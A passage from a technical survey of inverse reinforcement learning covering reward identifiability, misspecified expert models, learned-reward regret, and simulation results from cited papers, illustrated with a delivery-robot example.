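where $B_w$ is the largest permitted norm of the weights and $g_\perp(P)$ measures how strongly behaviour in $P$ depends on reward directions that none of the available dynamics reveal. The first term falls with the number of demonstrations. The second stays the same however many demonstrations the expert provides.

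In the swap example, let $w_a$ be the reward for taking $a$ and $w_B$ the reward at B. The true weights are $(1,0)$, and subtracting one point from both actions gives the alternative weights $(0,-1)$. Demonstrations in the original environment reveal only the difference $w_a-w_B$, which is 1 for both rewards. In the swapped environment, the choice depends only on the sum $w_a+w_B$, which is 1 for the true reward and −1 for the alternative. The original demonstrations contain no information about this sum, and a learner who returns the shortest compatible weight vector, $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, will be indifferent between the actions after the swap. Adding one environment with swapped destinations would make the second term zero.

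### Settling the rest by convention

When no further environments are available, the analyst has to rely on an assumption instead. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) fixes the average reward in each state under a chosen policy, much as GenPQR does. In the swap example, setting the rewards for $b$, A and B to zero gives the true reward, and setting them to 1, 0 and −1 gives the alternative. Both conventions fit the demonstrations perfectly.

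Once the convention is in place, the remaining problem is statistical, and Hao and colleagues compare two ways to solve it. The modular method first estimates the reward from the demonstrations and then uses it to plan in the new environment, so any error in the estimate carries over into the planning. The coupled method combines the equations for the reward and the new values into one min-max problem and solves them together, so the reward estimate can adjust to the new environment.

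Both methods give the same answer with unlimited data. With finite data, eliminating the reward unknowns from the coupled problem leaves an equation for the new values whose derivative with respect to those unknowns is zero. A small error $\delta$ in the first equation then shifts the equation for the new values only by order $\delta^2$, compared with order $\delta$ for the modular method. Sampling errors in the transitions of both environments remain. The coupled method also needs the original data to cover the states and actions that a good policy would use in the new environment. Coupling changes only the estimation, so it cannot correct a convention that picks the wrong reward.

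### What the expert believes

The theorems about several experts assume that each expert knows the dynamics. An operator who dislikes B but does not know about the swap will keep taking $a$ on 73% of trips, and an analyst who uses those trips as the second set of demonstrations will wrongly conclude that the operator likes $a$.

An observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict its behaviour without knowing its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an AI system that chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts the results of both in its training environment. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. The observer sees all the outcomes and knows that the system maximises them. Doctors then give the patients another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The treatments now succeed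 20% and 80% of the time under one causal model of the disease, but 80% and 40% of the time under another. Both models produce the same training data, so the observer cannot tell which one the system believes or which treatment it will prefer. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for ruling out a decision from behaviour alone. In this example neither treatment can be ruled out, because the advantage of the second over the first could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8.

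### Why simplicity does not separate values from mistakes

So far the model of the expert has been fixed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a preference for simple explanations is not enough when the analyst also has to learn how the expert turns rewards into actions.

We can describe an agent by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy. We can measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Three other pairs need only a short instruction added to the simplest pair that explains the behaviour, so they are almost as simple. In the first, the planner produces the same policy whatever the reward, which makes the behaviour compatible with a reward of zero. In the second, the reward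 is negated and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. In the third, a perfectly rational planner receives a reward of 1 for doing whatever the agent does. A realistic account of a person has to describe both preferences and biases, so it may well be longer, and a preference for short descriptions gives no reason to choose it.

The delivery robot's operator illustrates the second case. An imaginary operator who gains half a point for each minute and close pass, but has $\beta=-1$, makes the same choices as the real one, because $Q/\beta$ is unchanged when $Q$ and $\beta$ both change sign. This holds under any dynamics, so further environments do not help distinguish the two operators. A robot that maximised the imaginary operator's reward would take the worse route every time and lose 1.5 points per trip.

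SRM avoids this problem by fixing the model of the expert in the loss. Assuming $\beta=1$ excludes the second operator, but SRM does not test that assumption. If the analyst lets SRM choose between a class of rewards with $\beta=1$ and a class with $\beta=-1$, the two classes contain the same loss functions. They therefore have the same empirical risk, Rademacher complexity and covering numbers, so they tie for every sample.

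Within a class, SRM has no preference for simpler rewards, but the analyst can create one by putting each explanation in a class of its own. If an explanation takes $k$ bits to describe, it can receive a share $2^{-k}$ of the permitted failure probability $\delta$, which gives the penalty

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The complexity penalty in structural risk minimisation (SRM) shrinks as $n$ grows, but explanations that produce the same policy have the same risk, so SRM selects the one with the shorter description however much data there is. When choosing among these explanations, SRM is a simplicity prior, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies directly.

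One reply is that "almost as simple" leaves out a constant that depends on the programming language. In a language with a short command for maximising and none for minimising, the rational operator would have the shorter description. But an analyst who chooses the language for this reason is assuming something about people, and could state that assumption directly instead.

All the pairs produce the same policy, so an analyst who only wants to predict or imitate the operator can use any of them. The choice of pair matters when the robot is supposed to do better than the operator, because that requires identifying the operator's mistakes.

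A little outside information helps a great deal. Knowing that the operator prefers short trips to long ones is enough to rule out $\beta=-1$. The analyst could also pay the operator known amounts for different outcomes in a test task, learn the planner from the resulting choices, and then use that planner to infer the reward in the real task. This also assumes that the operator decides in the same way in both tasks, which further tests can check. Rolland and colleagues assume, as is usual in the theoretical literature, that every expert is soft-optimal.

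### Low error and high regret

An analyst who observes rewards directly, for instance because people rate each trip, can still end up with a bad policy. Fluri and colleagues (2024) show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can have a low average error on the data and still lead to high regret, because optimising it may steer the policy towards the situations where the reward is wrong.

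Suppose the robot mistakenly takes a shortcut across a building site once in 1,000 trips, and the shortcut's true return is −20. The learned reward gives the shortcut a return of 0 and is correct for every other trip. Its average error is only 0.02, but a planner that maximises the learned reward takes the shortcut every time and loses 15.25 points per trip compared with the best policy.

A short calculation shows when this cannot happen. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average absolute error of the learned reward $\hat r$ over the state-action pairs in the data. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which the best policy $\pi^*$ or the planner's policy $\hat\pi$ uses any pair more often than the data do. Over $T$ steps,

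$$J(\pi^*,r)-J(\hat\pi,r)\le\big[J(\pi^*,r)-J(\pi^*,\hat r)\big]+\big[J(\hat\pi,\hat r)-J(\hat\pi,r)\big]\le2TC\varepsilon,$$

where $J(\pi,r)$ is the return of $\pi$ under $r$. The first inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ is at least as good as $\pi^*$ under $\hat r$. If every pair makes up at least a fraction $p$ of the data, then $C\le1/p$, and a sufficiently small error does guarantee low regret. But "sufficiently small" can be very small. With 50 steps and a rarest pair that makes up 0.1% of the data, guaranteeing a regret of at most 1 requires an average error of 0.00001.

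Losses based on the expert's choices offer some protection, because the options an expert passes up are evidence about their value. If the shortcut were worth 0, a soft-optimal operator with $\beta=1$ would take it on about 98% of mornings, and a few ordinary deliveries would be enough to rule that out. This protection is weak in states that the expert rarely visits. Suppose only 1% of the logged deliveries were in the afternoon. The best minutes-only reward then has a divergence of just 0.009 from the operator's behaviour, but a planner that uses it always takes the park. This loses 0.015 points per trip on the logged mix of mornings and afternoons, and 1.5 points per trip if the robot later works only in the afternoon.

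Penalising the planner for departing from the expert's policy reduces the problem but may not solve it. A common penalty is $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's policy, which multiplies the expert's probability for each route by $\exp(\hat r/\lambda)$ and rescales. With $\lambda=1$, the robot takes the shortcut across the building site on 6% of mornings and 22% of afternoons; with $\lambda=0.5$, it does so on 78% of mornings and 99% of afternoons. Limiting $C$ directly is safer. If the robot may take each route at most twice as often as the operator does, it uses the shortcut on at most 0.2% of trips, which lowers its return by only about 0.03 points per trip. It can still take the better of the two ordinary routes on all other trips.

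## Sensitivity: what happens when the assumptions about expert and data are wrong

The limits described so far apply even when every assumption holds. The guarantees also depend on assumptions about the log and the expert that real data can violate. The table lists each assumption with a result that uses it.

| Assumption | Used by | If it fails | Can the log reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent trajectories | SRM theorem of Qu and colleagues | Margins are too small | Yes |
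| Bounded rewards and scores | SRM theorem of Qu and colleagues | The confidence term is invalid | Only in part |
| Classes listed in advance | SRM theorem of Qu and colleagues | The true failure probability is higher | No |
| Known policy form | Policy-gradient loss | The gradient tests the wrong changes | Yes |
| Known dynamics | Fast-rate theorem for linear rewards | The reward can be wrong even with unlimited data | Yes for the environment, no for the expert's beliefs |
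| Known temperature | Transfer bounds of Villin and colleagues | The reward has the wrong scale | No |
| Optimal or soft-optimal expert | All of the above, in one form or the other | The reward can be wrong even with unlimited data | Sometimes, if the reward class is small |

### Assumptions about the log

Suppose the delivery robot's 200 deliveries come from 20 shifts of ten, and losses within a shift have a correlation of 0.3 because traffic affects the whole shift. The variance of the average loss is then $1+9\times0.3=3.7$ times what it would be under independence, so the log is only as informative about the average loss as about 54 independent deliveries. In the earlier illustration, structural risk minimisation (SRM) switched to the correct class only after 60 to 70 deliveries, so an analyst who computes the penalty for 200 deliveries would switch too early. The analyst can estimate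 the correlation from the log, and can treat each shift as one observation if the shifts are independent.

Bounds on the policy scores are harder to verify. In the speed example, the score equals the operator's normally distributed error. The largest of 50,000 such errors is typically about 4.3, but a longer log would contain larger ones, so no log can establish a bound. The designer can impose a bound by limiting the robot's speed. If the limit keeps scores below 4.3 instead of 1, the confidence term in the SRM theorem is 4.3 times as large, and it takes about 18 times as many trajectories to offset this.

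The SRM theorem also assumes that the analyst lists the $C$ candidate classes before looking at the data. An analyst who tries 1,000 classes and reports three has to split the failure probability $\delta$ among all 1,000. For the two-feature class with 200 deliveries, this raises the counting margin from 0.147 to 0.190. The correction is small, but it requires knowing how many classes the analyst tried, which the log doesn't record. A test on fresh deliveries is valid however many classes the analyst tried.

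Qu and colleagues assume that the form of the expert's policy is known or well chosen, and estimate only its parameters. If the analyst leaves out a parameter, they cannot use the gradient to test whether changing it would raise the return. This assumption is the easiest to check because the log contains the actions. For example, a policy that ignores the time of day predicts an even split between park and street. On average, about 14 deliveries are enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 against that policy.

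### Errors in the expert model that do little harm

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the analyst's model of the expert as a function $f$ from rewards to policies, and the expert's actual way of choosing as another function $g$. With unlimited data, the analyst finds a reward $\hat r$ that satisfies $f(\hat r)=g(r)$, where $r$ is the true reward. The model is robust to the difference between $f$ and $g$ if every such $\hat r$ is equivalent to $r$, meaning that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, under a stronger definition, that they rank all policies in the same order.

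How much error inverse reinforcement learning tolerates depends on the assumed expert model. The Boltzmann model makes action probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\beta)$, where $Q^*$ is the optimal value without an entropy bonus and $\beta$ is the temperature. It recovers the right optimal policies if and only if the real expert gives every action a positive probability and the best actions the highest probability. It preserves the whole ranking of policies only if the real expert is also a Boltzmann expert, possibly with a different temperature. Similarly, the soft-optimal model preserves the whole ranking only if the real expert is also soft-optimal, possibly with a different temperature. The perfectly optimal model tolerates no error.

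In the robot problem, the Boltzmann and soft-optimal models agree because each delivery involves one decision. If the operator's temperature is $\beta=1$ and the analyst assumes $\beta=2$, every learned weight doubles. A planner that maximises the learned reward still chooses the right routes, but the scale matters when the planner adds other penalties in known units. With a toll of two points on the street, the true reward favours the park on afternoons, but the doubled reward still favours the street. The analyst cannot detect the error from the log because behaviour depends only on the ratio of the reward to the temperature.

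Villin and colleagues also assume a known temperature. They extend their transfer bounds to experts who violate the model, at the cost of an additional error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. For a single decision we can calculate the suboptimality caused by a wrong temperature. If the expert has temperature $\beta_E$ and the analyst assumes $\beta_A$, the expert's shortfall in return plus entropy bonus, at the assumed temperature, is approximately

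$$\frac{\beta_A}{2}\Big(\frac1{\beta_E}-\frac1{\beta_A}\Big)^2\operatorname{Var}(r),$$

where the variance is over the expert's choice of action. The cost is therefore roughly quadratic in the mismatch. For the robot's operator, assuming 1.1 instead of 1 costs 0.0016 points per trip, and assuming 1.2 costs 0.0059.

A temperature that varies between situations does more damage. Suppose the operator gets tired and has $\beta=3$ in the afternoon. An analyst who assumes $\beta=1$ throughout infers the right cost per minute, 0.5, but a cost of only 0.33 per close pass. The best routes stay the same, as the result for the Boltzmann model predicts, but the ranking changes. Always taking the park and always taking the street are equally good under the operator's reward, but the learned reward rates the park half a point per trip higher.

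### Small errors in the discount factor or the dynamics

In the same paper, Skalse and Abate proved that the standard models are not robust to any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, but they presumed that a small error would change the policies only slightly. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that this presumption is false in the worst case.

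A distance between rewards can replace equivalence. To compute it, one removes potential shaping and any change that leaves the expected reward of every action the same, scales both rewards to length one, and takes half the Euclidean distance between them. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward under which all policies are equally good is 0.5 away from any reward that distinguishes between them, and two scaled rewards at right angles are about 0.71 apart. A constant multiple of the distance bounds the worst-case regret as a share of the range of returns.

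A model $f$ is $\varepsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$ if it meets four conditions:

1. Whenever $f(r_1)=g(r_2)$, the distance between $r_1$ and $r_2$ is at most $\varepsilon$.
2. The same holds whenever $f(r_1)=f(r_2)$, so the model also works when it is correct.
3. The model $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can produce.
4. The two functions differ.

For soft-optimal and Boltzmann models, their Theorem 1 gives an exact answer. The model tolerates an expert if and only if the expert acts like a correctly modelled one whose reward has moved by at most $\varepsilon$. Theorems 4 and 5 then cover the discount factor and the dynamics. If the analyst has either one wrong, by however little, the standard models are not $\varepsilon$-robust for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5. (For the discount factor, the actions must have some effect on the next state.)

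The proof for the discount factor uses large rewards that cancel. Suppose an agent can go to its destination directly or through an intermediate stop. Adding 180 points for reaching the stop and subtracting 200 for the next step leaves the detour's value unchanged at a discount factor of 0.9, because $180-0.9\times200=0$. At 0.89, the same change makes the detour worth two points more.

The proof for the dynamics uses rewards that depend on where an action leads. Skalse and Abate's example is a slippery grid on which the action "right" moves the agent straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1, so an expert on the slippery grid behaves the same under either. On a grid without slipping, the second reward penalises moving right. A class of rewards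 that depend only on the state and the action cannot contain both rewards.

Bounded rewards also limit the damage. Let $V$ be the expert's value function, and let the subscripts $E$ and $A$ mark the discount factor and dynamics of the expert and the analyst. Substituting the softmax rule into the formula for compatible rewards shows that, with a class large enough to fit the behaviour, the analyst's planner acts as if the reward were

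$$\hat r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma_E\,\mathbb E_E[V(s')\mid s,a]-\gamma_A\,\mathbb E_A[V(s')\mid s,a].$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma_E=0.9$ and the entropy bonus is negligible, the values span at most 10 points. If the analyst assumes 0.89 instead of 0.9, the reward shifts by at most ±0.05, apart from a constant. The resulting regret in the analyst's own model is at most a tenth of the highest possible return, and the error is proportional to the mismatch. This is consistent with Theorem 4, which allows rewards of any size and measures the damage relative to the part of the return that the agent's choices can affect. If those choices affect only a twentieth of the return, an error of a tenth can still reverse the ranking.

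The same difference in scale explains their Theorem 3, which concerns small errors in the observed policy. No model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward is robust to such errors, for any $\varepsilon$ below 1. An operator who prefers the park by 0.01 points takes the park route on 50.25% of trips, and one who prefers the street by 0.01 points takes it on 49.75%. The two rewards are at the maximum distance, and telling them apart at odds of 20 to 1 takes about 60,000 deliveries. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size does not help, because ten points for every completed delivery would satisfy the requirement without affecting any choice. But choosing the wrong route loses only 0.01 points per trip. If an operator had a clear preference of 1.5 points, their behaviour would have to change by 32 percentage points before the inferred preference reversed.

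### How errors in a human model carry over to the reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also prove, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, that a small error in the assumed policy can cause a large error in the inferred reward weights. For any dataset with continuous actions, they construct a true policy that is within an arbitrarily small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the assumed one in every state and for every reward, yet makes the squared error in the weights exceed half its largest possible value. The construction changes the policy only at the logged state-action pairs, which have almost no probability when actions are continuous but completely determine the likelihood. They consider such an adversarial expert unlikely in practice.

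Their positive result requires strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward weights, curves downwards at a rate of at least $c$. Let $w^*$ be the true weights, $\hat w$ the weights fitted with the wrong model, $\pi_E$ the expert's policy and $\pi_w$ the policy that the model predicts for $w$. With unlimited data the argument takes one line. If $L$ is the expected negative log-likelihood,

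$$\frac c2\|\hat w-w^*\|^2\le L(w^*)-L(\hat w)\le D(\pi_E\|\pi_{w^*}),$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence averaged over the states that the expert visits. The first step uses the curvature, and the second holds because $L(w)$ equals $D(\pi_E\|\pi_w)$ plus a constant. The squared error is therefore at most $2/c$ times the divergence. Hong and colleagues assume that the correct model would recover the true weights exactly from the data, so their bound has no term for sampling error or for compatible rewards.

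They require the curvature in every state separately, which is too strict for the robot problem. A choice between two routes depends on only one combination of the two weights, so the likelihood in any one state is flat in another direction. The argument above needs the curvature only on average over states, and mornings and afternoons together provide it.

Suppose the operator underestimates how many pedestrians use the park in the afternoon. The true number of close passes is eight, and the analyst assumes the operator knows this.

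| Close passes the operator expects | Afternoon trips through the park | Inferred cost per pass | Distance from the true reward | Planner's afternoon route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18% | 0.50 | 0 | Street |
| 7.5 | 22% | 0.46 | 0.05 | Street |
| 6 | 38% | 0.33 | 0.23 | Street |
| 4 | 62% | 0.17 | 0.53 | Park |

A small false belief leads to a small error. If the operator expects 7.5 passes, the bound on the error in the weights is 0.10 and the actual error is 0.04. If the operator expects four passes, the bound is 0.96 and the actual error is 0.33, which is enough to make the planner choose the wrong route. An operator who expects six passes behaves exactly like the tired operator with $\beta=3$ in the afternoon, so the log cannot be used to tell which mistake the operator is making.

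Hong and colleagues report that small model errors did not cause large reward errors for several simulated biases or for a bias derived from human demonstrations. But some simple navigation tasks lack the required curvature, so an analyst cannot assume it.

Modelling the expert's type of mistake approximately can be much better than not modelling it at all. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), inference was very poor when it assumed a Boltzmann expert but the simulated person was, for example, short-sighted. It was often much better when it assumed the right type of irrationality with a wrong parameter. The robot example shows why. If the operator expects four passes and the analyst assumes five, the inferred cost per pass is 0.33 instead of 0.17, and the planner takes the street again.

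### Demonstrators with a declared margin of error

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) avoids modelling how people make mistakes. For each demonstrator $k$, the analyst declares an upper limit $\varepsilon_k$ on how far the demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible. The method keeps every reward that satisfies all the limits. Each limit adds linear constraints, so adding demonstrators can only shrink the set.

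Suppose the robot's costs per minute and per close pass are non-negative and sum to one. The operator's behaviour falls 0.27 points per trip short of the best. With a declared limit of 0.3, the cost per minute must lie between 0.45 and 0.70. A second demonstrator always takes the street and falls 0.75 points short. With a declared limit of 0.9 for this demonstrator, the cost per minute can be at most 0.60. Every reward that satisfies both restrictions favours the park in the morning and the street in the afternoon, although neither demonstrator is close to optimal.

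Theorem 3.7 of Kim and colleagues covers such cases. If each reward under which the optimal policy would do much worse is ruled out by at least one demonstrator's limit, then that policy is nearly optimal under every remaining reward. Theorem 3.6 applies when a mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour is close to optimal and the declared limits are small. Kim and colleagues also construct datasets for which the error bound in Theorem 3.6 is arbitrarily small, while maximum-entropy and ranking-based methods keep a constant error. Maximum likelihood tends to assign high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, including their common mistakes.

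The declared limits have to come from outside the log. If the analyst declares 0.2 for the operator, the cost per minute appears to lie between 0.63 and 0.67, a narrow range that excludes the true value of 0.5. Here the second demonstrator reveals the error, because no reward satisfies both limits. With the operator alone, the error would not show, because the set of rewards that satisfy the limit is empty only for limits below 0.18.

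Skalse and Abate do not rule out this guarantee. They study what an analyst can infer from one policy and a wrong model of the expert, whereas Kim and colleagues add correct information about the size of each demonstrator's mistakes. Kim and colleagues' guarantee also covers only the optimal policy in one environment with known dynamics, not the ranking of all policies or transfer to new environments.

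### How a richer class hides a wrong expert model

When the expert model is wrong, a larger reward class can fit the data better but give a worse reward. For example, consider two classes that both contain the true reward of the operator who expects four passes. The first has a single weight, so a minute and a close pass carry the same penalty. The second has separate weights for minutes and passes.

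| Class | Lowest risk | Cost per minute | Cost per pass | Regret per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight | 0.674 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two weights | 0.569 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.75 |

The one-weight class predicts the same share of good choices in the morning and the afternoon, so it fits the log badly. But it keeps the right ratio between the two costs, and a planner that uses it chooses the best routes. The two-weight class reproduces the operator's behaviour exactly by treating the false belief as a lower cost per pass, so a planner that uses it goes through the park every afternoon. Akaike's criterion selects the two-weight class after roughly ten deliveries, and SRM does too once the complexity penalty is small enough. The oracle inequality still holds, because the selected reward has the lowest risk.

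A larger reward class can fit the expert's policy even when the assumed decision model is wrong, because the reward $\beta\ln\pi(a\mid s)$ reproduces any policy $\pi$ that takes every action with positive probability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* separates statistical misspecification, where the function classes are too small, from behavioural misspecification, where the expert does not follow the assumed decision model. Its error bounds cover statistical misspecification. Under behavioural misspecification, the method still converges to a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the expert's.

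A poor fit in a small class is therefore useful evidence, although it does not show whether the reward class or the expert model is wrong. Using SRM to choose the expert model as well would not settle the question, because a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish values from mistakes. Demonstrations in a situation that the operator understands correctly are more informative. Suppose roadworks add three close passes to the street in the morning, and the operator can see them. The true reward predicts that the operator will choose the park on 95% of these mornings, and the fitted two-weight reward predicts 88%. About 100 deliveries would, on average, give odds of 20 to 1 against the fitted reward. A class with a separate reward for each route in each situation would fit these deliveries too, so the analyst would see no sign of a problem.

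## Simulations: selecting the class and transferring the reward

In a simulation, the experimenter specifies the expert's true reward, which a log of behaviour does not record. The experimenter builds an expert that pursues this reward and hides the reward from the learning algorithm. The experimenter can then easily check whether a selection rule picks the right class, and measure how much return is lost by using the learned reward in environments not used in training.

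### Five polynomial classes for a control problem

Qu and colleagues tested structural risk minimisation (SRM) with their policy-gradient loss on linear-quadratic control, a standard engineering problem. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, the controller's action is proportional to the state, and the reward penalises squared states and squared actions. They trained a controller for 60 episodes, then recorded trajectories of 50 steps from random starting states, with a discount factor of 0.9. They used SRM to choose among five nested classes of reward functions.

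| Class | Features |
|---|---|
| 1 | States and actions |
| 2 | Class 1 plus second-order terms in the states |
| 3 | Class 2 plus second-order terms in the actions |
| 4 | Class 3 plus third-order terms in the states |
| 5 | Class 4 plus third-order terms in the actions |

Class 3 is the smallest that contains the true reward. Qu and colleagues used 1,000 trajectories and averaged the results over 50 runs. The empirical risk fell until class 3 and hardly changed after that, while the penalty kept rising, so the sum was lowest for class 3. In a few runs SRM chose class 1 or 2 instead.

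The result confirms that SRM can find the right class when that class is among the candidates and data are plentiful. It does not show that the Rademacher penalty is better than a simpler rule, because the test did not compare it with alternatives such as held-out trajectories or Akaike's criterion. Qu and colleagues also argue that SRM will choose smaller classes when data are scarce, but they ran the selection only with 1,000 trajectories. With 100, the penalty would be about 3.2 times as large, so this prediction would be easy to check.

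The theorem requires a factor of $2K$ in the penalty, where $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, but the objective that Qu and colleagues give for the simulation has $1/(2K)$. Since $K=1$ for their loss, the penalty in the simulation would be a quarter of the theoretical one. This may be a misprint. If it isn't, the oracle inequality does not cover the procedure they ran.

SRM can select the class that contains the actual reward and still choose the wrong reward from it. In the speed example, the operator aims for $a=0$ and the actual reward is $-a^2$. The first class contains only the reward $a$, under which faster is always better, and the second contains every weighted average of $a$ and $-a^2$. The lowest expected loss is 1.00 in the first class and 0.71 in the second, so SRM selects the second if its extra penalty is below 0.29. It then chooses a reward of about $0.66a-0.34a^2$,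 which is highest at a speed 0.97 above the operator's target, because the actual reward has a higher loss of 1.60.

The same thing could happen in the control problem, since class 3 also includes linear terms. In a separate test, Qu and colleagues gave the algorithm only the correct second-order features, and the error in the fitted weights fell as the number of trajectories grew. They don't report the weights that SRM chose from the five classes, or the return of a controller trained on the selected reward.

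### Choosing a planning horizon

To test their claim that a lower discount factor than the expert's often works better, Xu and colleagues built four tasks on grids. Two, called Gridworld, have rewards only at random goals, with four goals on a 10-by-10 grid and six on a 15-by-15 grid. In the other two, called Objectworld, the reward is a function of nearby objects, linear in one task and non-linear in the other. The expert's discount factor was 0.99 throughout, and each task had ten random environments.

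The simulations used two algorithms to fit rewards, one based on linear programming and one on maximum entropy. Error was the number of states in which the learned policy's action differed from the expert's. The best discount factor was below 0.99 in all four tasks, for both algorithms and every amount of data. With limited data, raising the discount factor from a low value typically reduced the error to a minimum, then increased it sharply.

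Cross-validation chose discount factors that led to almost the same number of errors as those chosen by an oracle that could check the policy in every state, and to clearly fewer errors than a discount factor of 0.99 did. Xu and colleagues show the size of this gain only as curves.

The results agree less well with the theorem. According to the bound, the best discount factor should rise steadily with the amount of data. In the simulations, it was high with very little data, fell sharply as data were added and then rose gradually. Xu and colleagues explain the high initial value by suggesting that a long horizon lets the algorithm extrapolate the expert's choices to nearby states missing from the log. This is plausible, but the bound has no term for such a benefit.

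Ties in the validation scores could also have contributed. With ten state-action pairs, an 80–20 split leaves two for validation, so the 20 candidate discount factors can get at most three different scores. The selected factor then depends largely on how the program breaks ties.

With abundant data, the linear-programming algorithm made few errors even at very low discount factors, because it could match the expert's action in each state. The maximum-entropy algorithm could not do this, because its reward was linear in the state features. Xu and colleagues only compare discount factors with each other. A comparison with behavioural cloning would help, because copying the expert is already correct in every state the log covers.

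The error count is also a rough substitute for the return, the quantity the theorem bounds. It gives a wrong turn in a corner the agent rarely visits the same weight as one next to the goal. These simulations are good evidence for tuning the horizon, but they only weakly support the bound that motivated them.

### Selecting features one at a time

An analyst can also start from a long list of features and keep the most useful ones. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) uses the state variables, their squares and their products as candidates, so four state variables give 14 candidates. A policy that matches the expert's average of every candidate also matches the mean and covariance of the states the expert visits.

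The ranking relies on the maximum-entropy model, in which a trajectory's log-probability is a weighted sum of its feature totals plus a constant. The algorithm estimates the density of the expert's states at each point and adds up the log-densities along each trajectory. It then ranks the features by how strongly their totals correlate with this sum. It fits weights to the top features by maximum-entropy IRL, training a new policy for each weight update.

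Baimukashev and colleagues tested the method on three standard control tasks, with 100 or 200 expert trajectories each. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pendulum upright and holds it there. In CartPole, it balances a pole on a moving cart. In Acrobot, it swings a two-link arm above a certain height. The table shows the average true return over ten test runs, where higher is better. The last row gives a published benchmark for reinforcement learning on the true reward.

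| Features | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| Random selection | −847 | 8 | −500 |
| Chosen by hand | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| All candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
| Automatic selection | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| True reward | −157 | 500 | −74 |

Selecting features made a large difference to the return only in CartPole. In the other two tasks the full list did about as well, so the feared overfitting did not reduce the return there. The hand-chosen features failed in two tasks, although Baimukashev and colleagues had refined them by trial and error. Small differences in the table mean little. In Pendulum, for example, the benchmark's return has a standard deviation of 89, while the returns of the best three feature sets are within 7 points of each other.

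In Pendulum and Acrobot, selecting features also brought the states visited by the learned policy closer to the expert's than using every candidate did, although the returns were similar. Policies with similar returns can therefore behave differently in ways that might matter in another environment.

In at least two of the tasks, the candidates cannot express the true reward. Pendulum's reward penalises torque, but the candidates depend only on the state. CartPole's reward is one point for every step with the pole upright, and the candidates do not include a constant. The CartPole result shows that a class without the true reward can still contain a reward function that leads to good behaviour. No theorem predicted this, and the experiment does not compare the method with a complexity penalty.

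The ranking has two weaknesses. First, the density of states depends on the environment as well as on preferences. If every route of the delivery robot crosses the same bridge, the bridge will appear in every log whether or not the operator likes it. Second, a ranking does not determine how many features to keep, the question SRM addresses. Qu and colleagues later objected that the method ignores the complexity of the reward class and leaves out features of the actions. Their own classes include actions and carry a complexity penalty, but they did not run the two methods on the same task.

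### Using the learned reward in new environments

The experiments so far evaluate the learned policy in the environment that produced the demonstrations. Villin and colleagues instead test transfer, the main reason for learning a reward. Their randomly generated problems have 20 states, five actions and 100 steps. The reward has a separate weight for each state-action pair, so the class contains the true reward. The expert is soft-optimal with a known temperature.

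The learner can request 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments that share the reward but differ in their transitions. It then uses the learned reward to plan in each of 1,000 unseen environments. The score is the largest loss in any of these, measured in return plus entropy bonus. The ten environments are either uniformly diverse, meaning that rewards transfer about equally poorly between any two of them, or arbitrarily diverse, meaning that some resemble each other and others are isolated.

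The table shows the worst-case loss, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. The two-phase method cycles through the environments for a third of the demonstrations and then requests the most informative ones. The last four rows show the fixed-environment and imitation methods. GAIL is an adversarial imitation method, trained here in one environment. RIME trains a single policy to imitate experts in several environments.

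| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Two-phase method | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (an older active method) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through all ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one fixed environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| RIME | 4.91 | 24.47 |

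The standard errors are all below 0.5, and below 0.2 for most rows, so chance does not explain the main differences. But the table does not include a random policy for comparison, so it is hard to judge how serious a loss of 13 or 24 is.

Contrary to the usual argument for IRL, a reward learned in one environment did worse than a cloned policy in both sets. This is probably because the planner optimises the whole learned reward, including the parts that demonstrations from one environment cannot determine, whereas the cloned policy only repeats choices that the expert made. The theory does not predict whether the resulting loss will exceed the loss from cloning.

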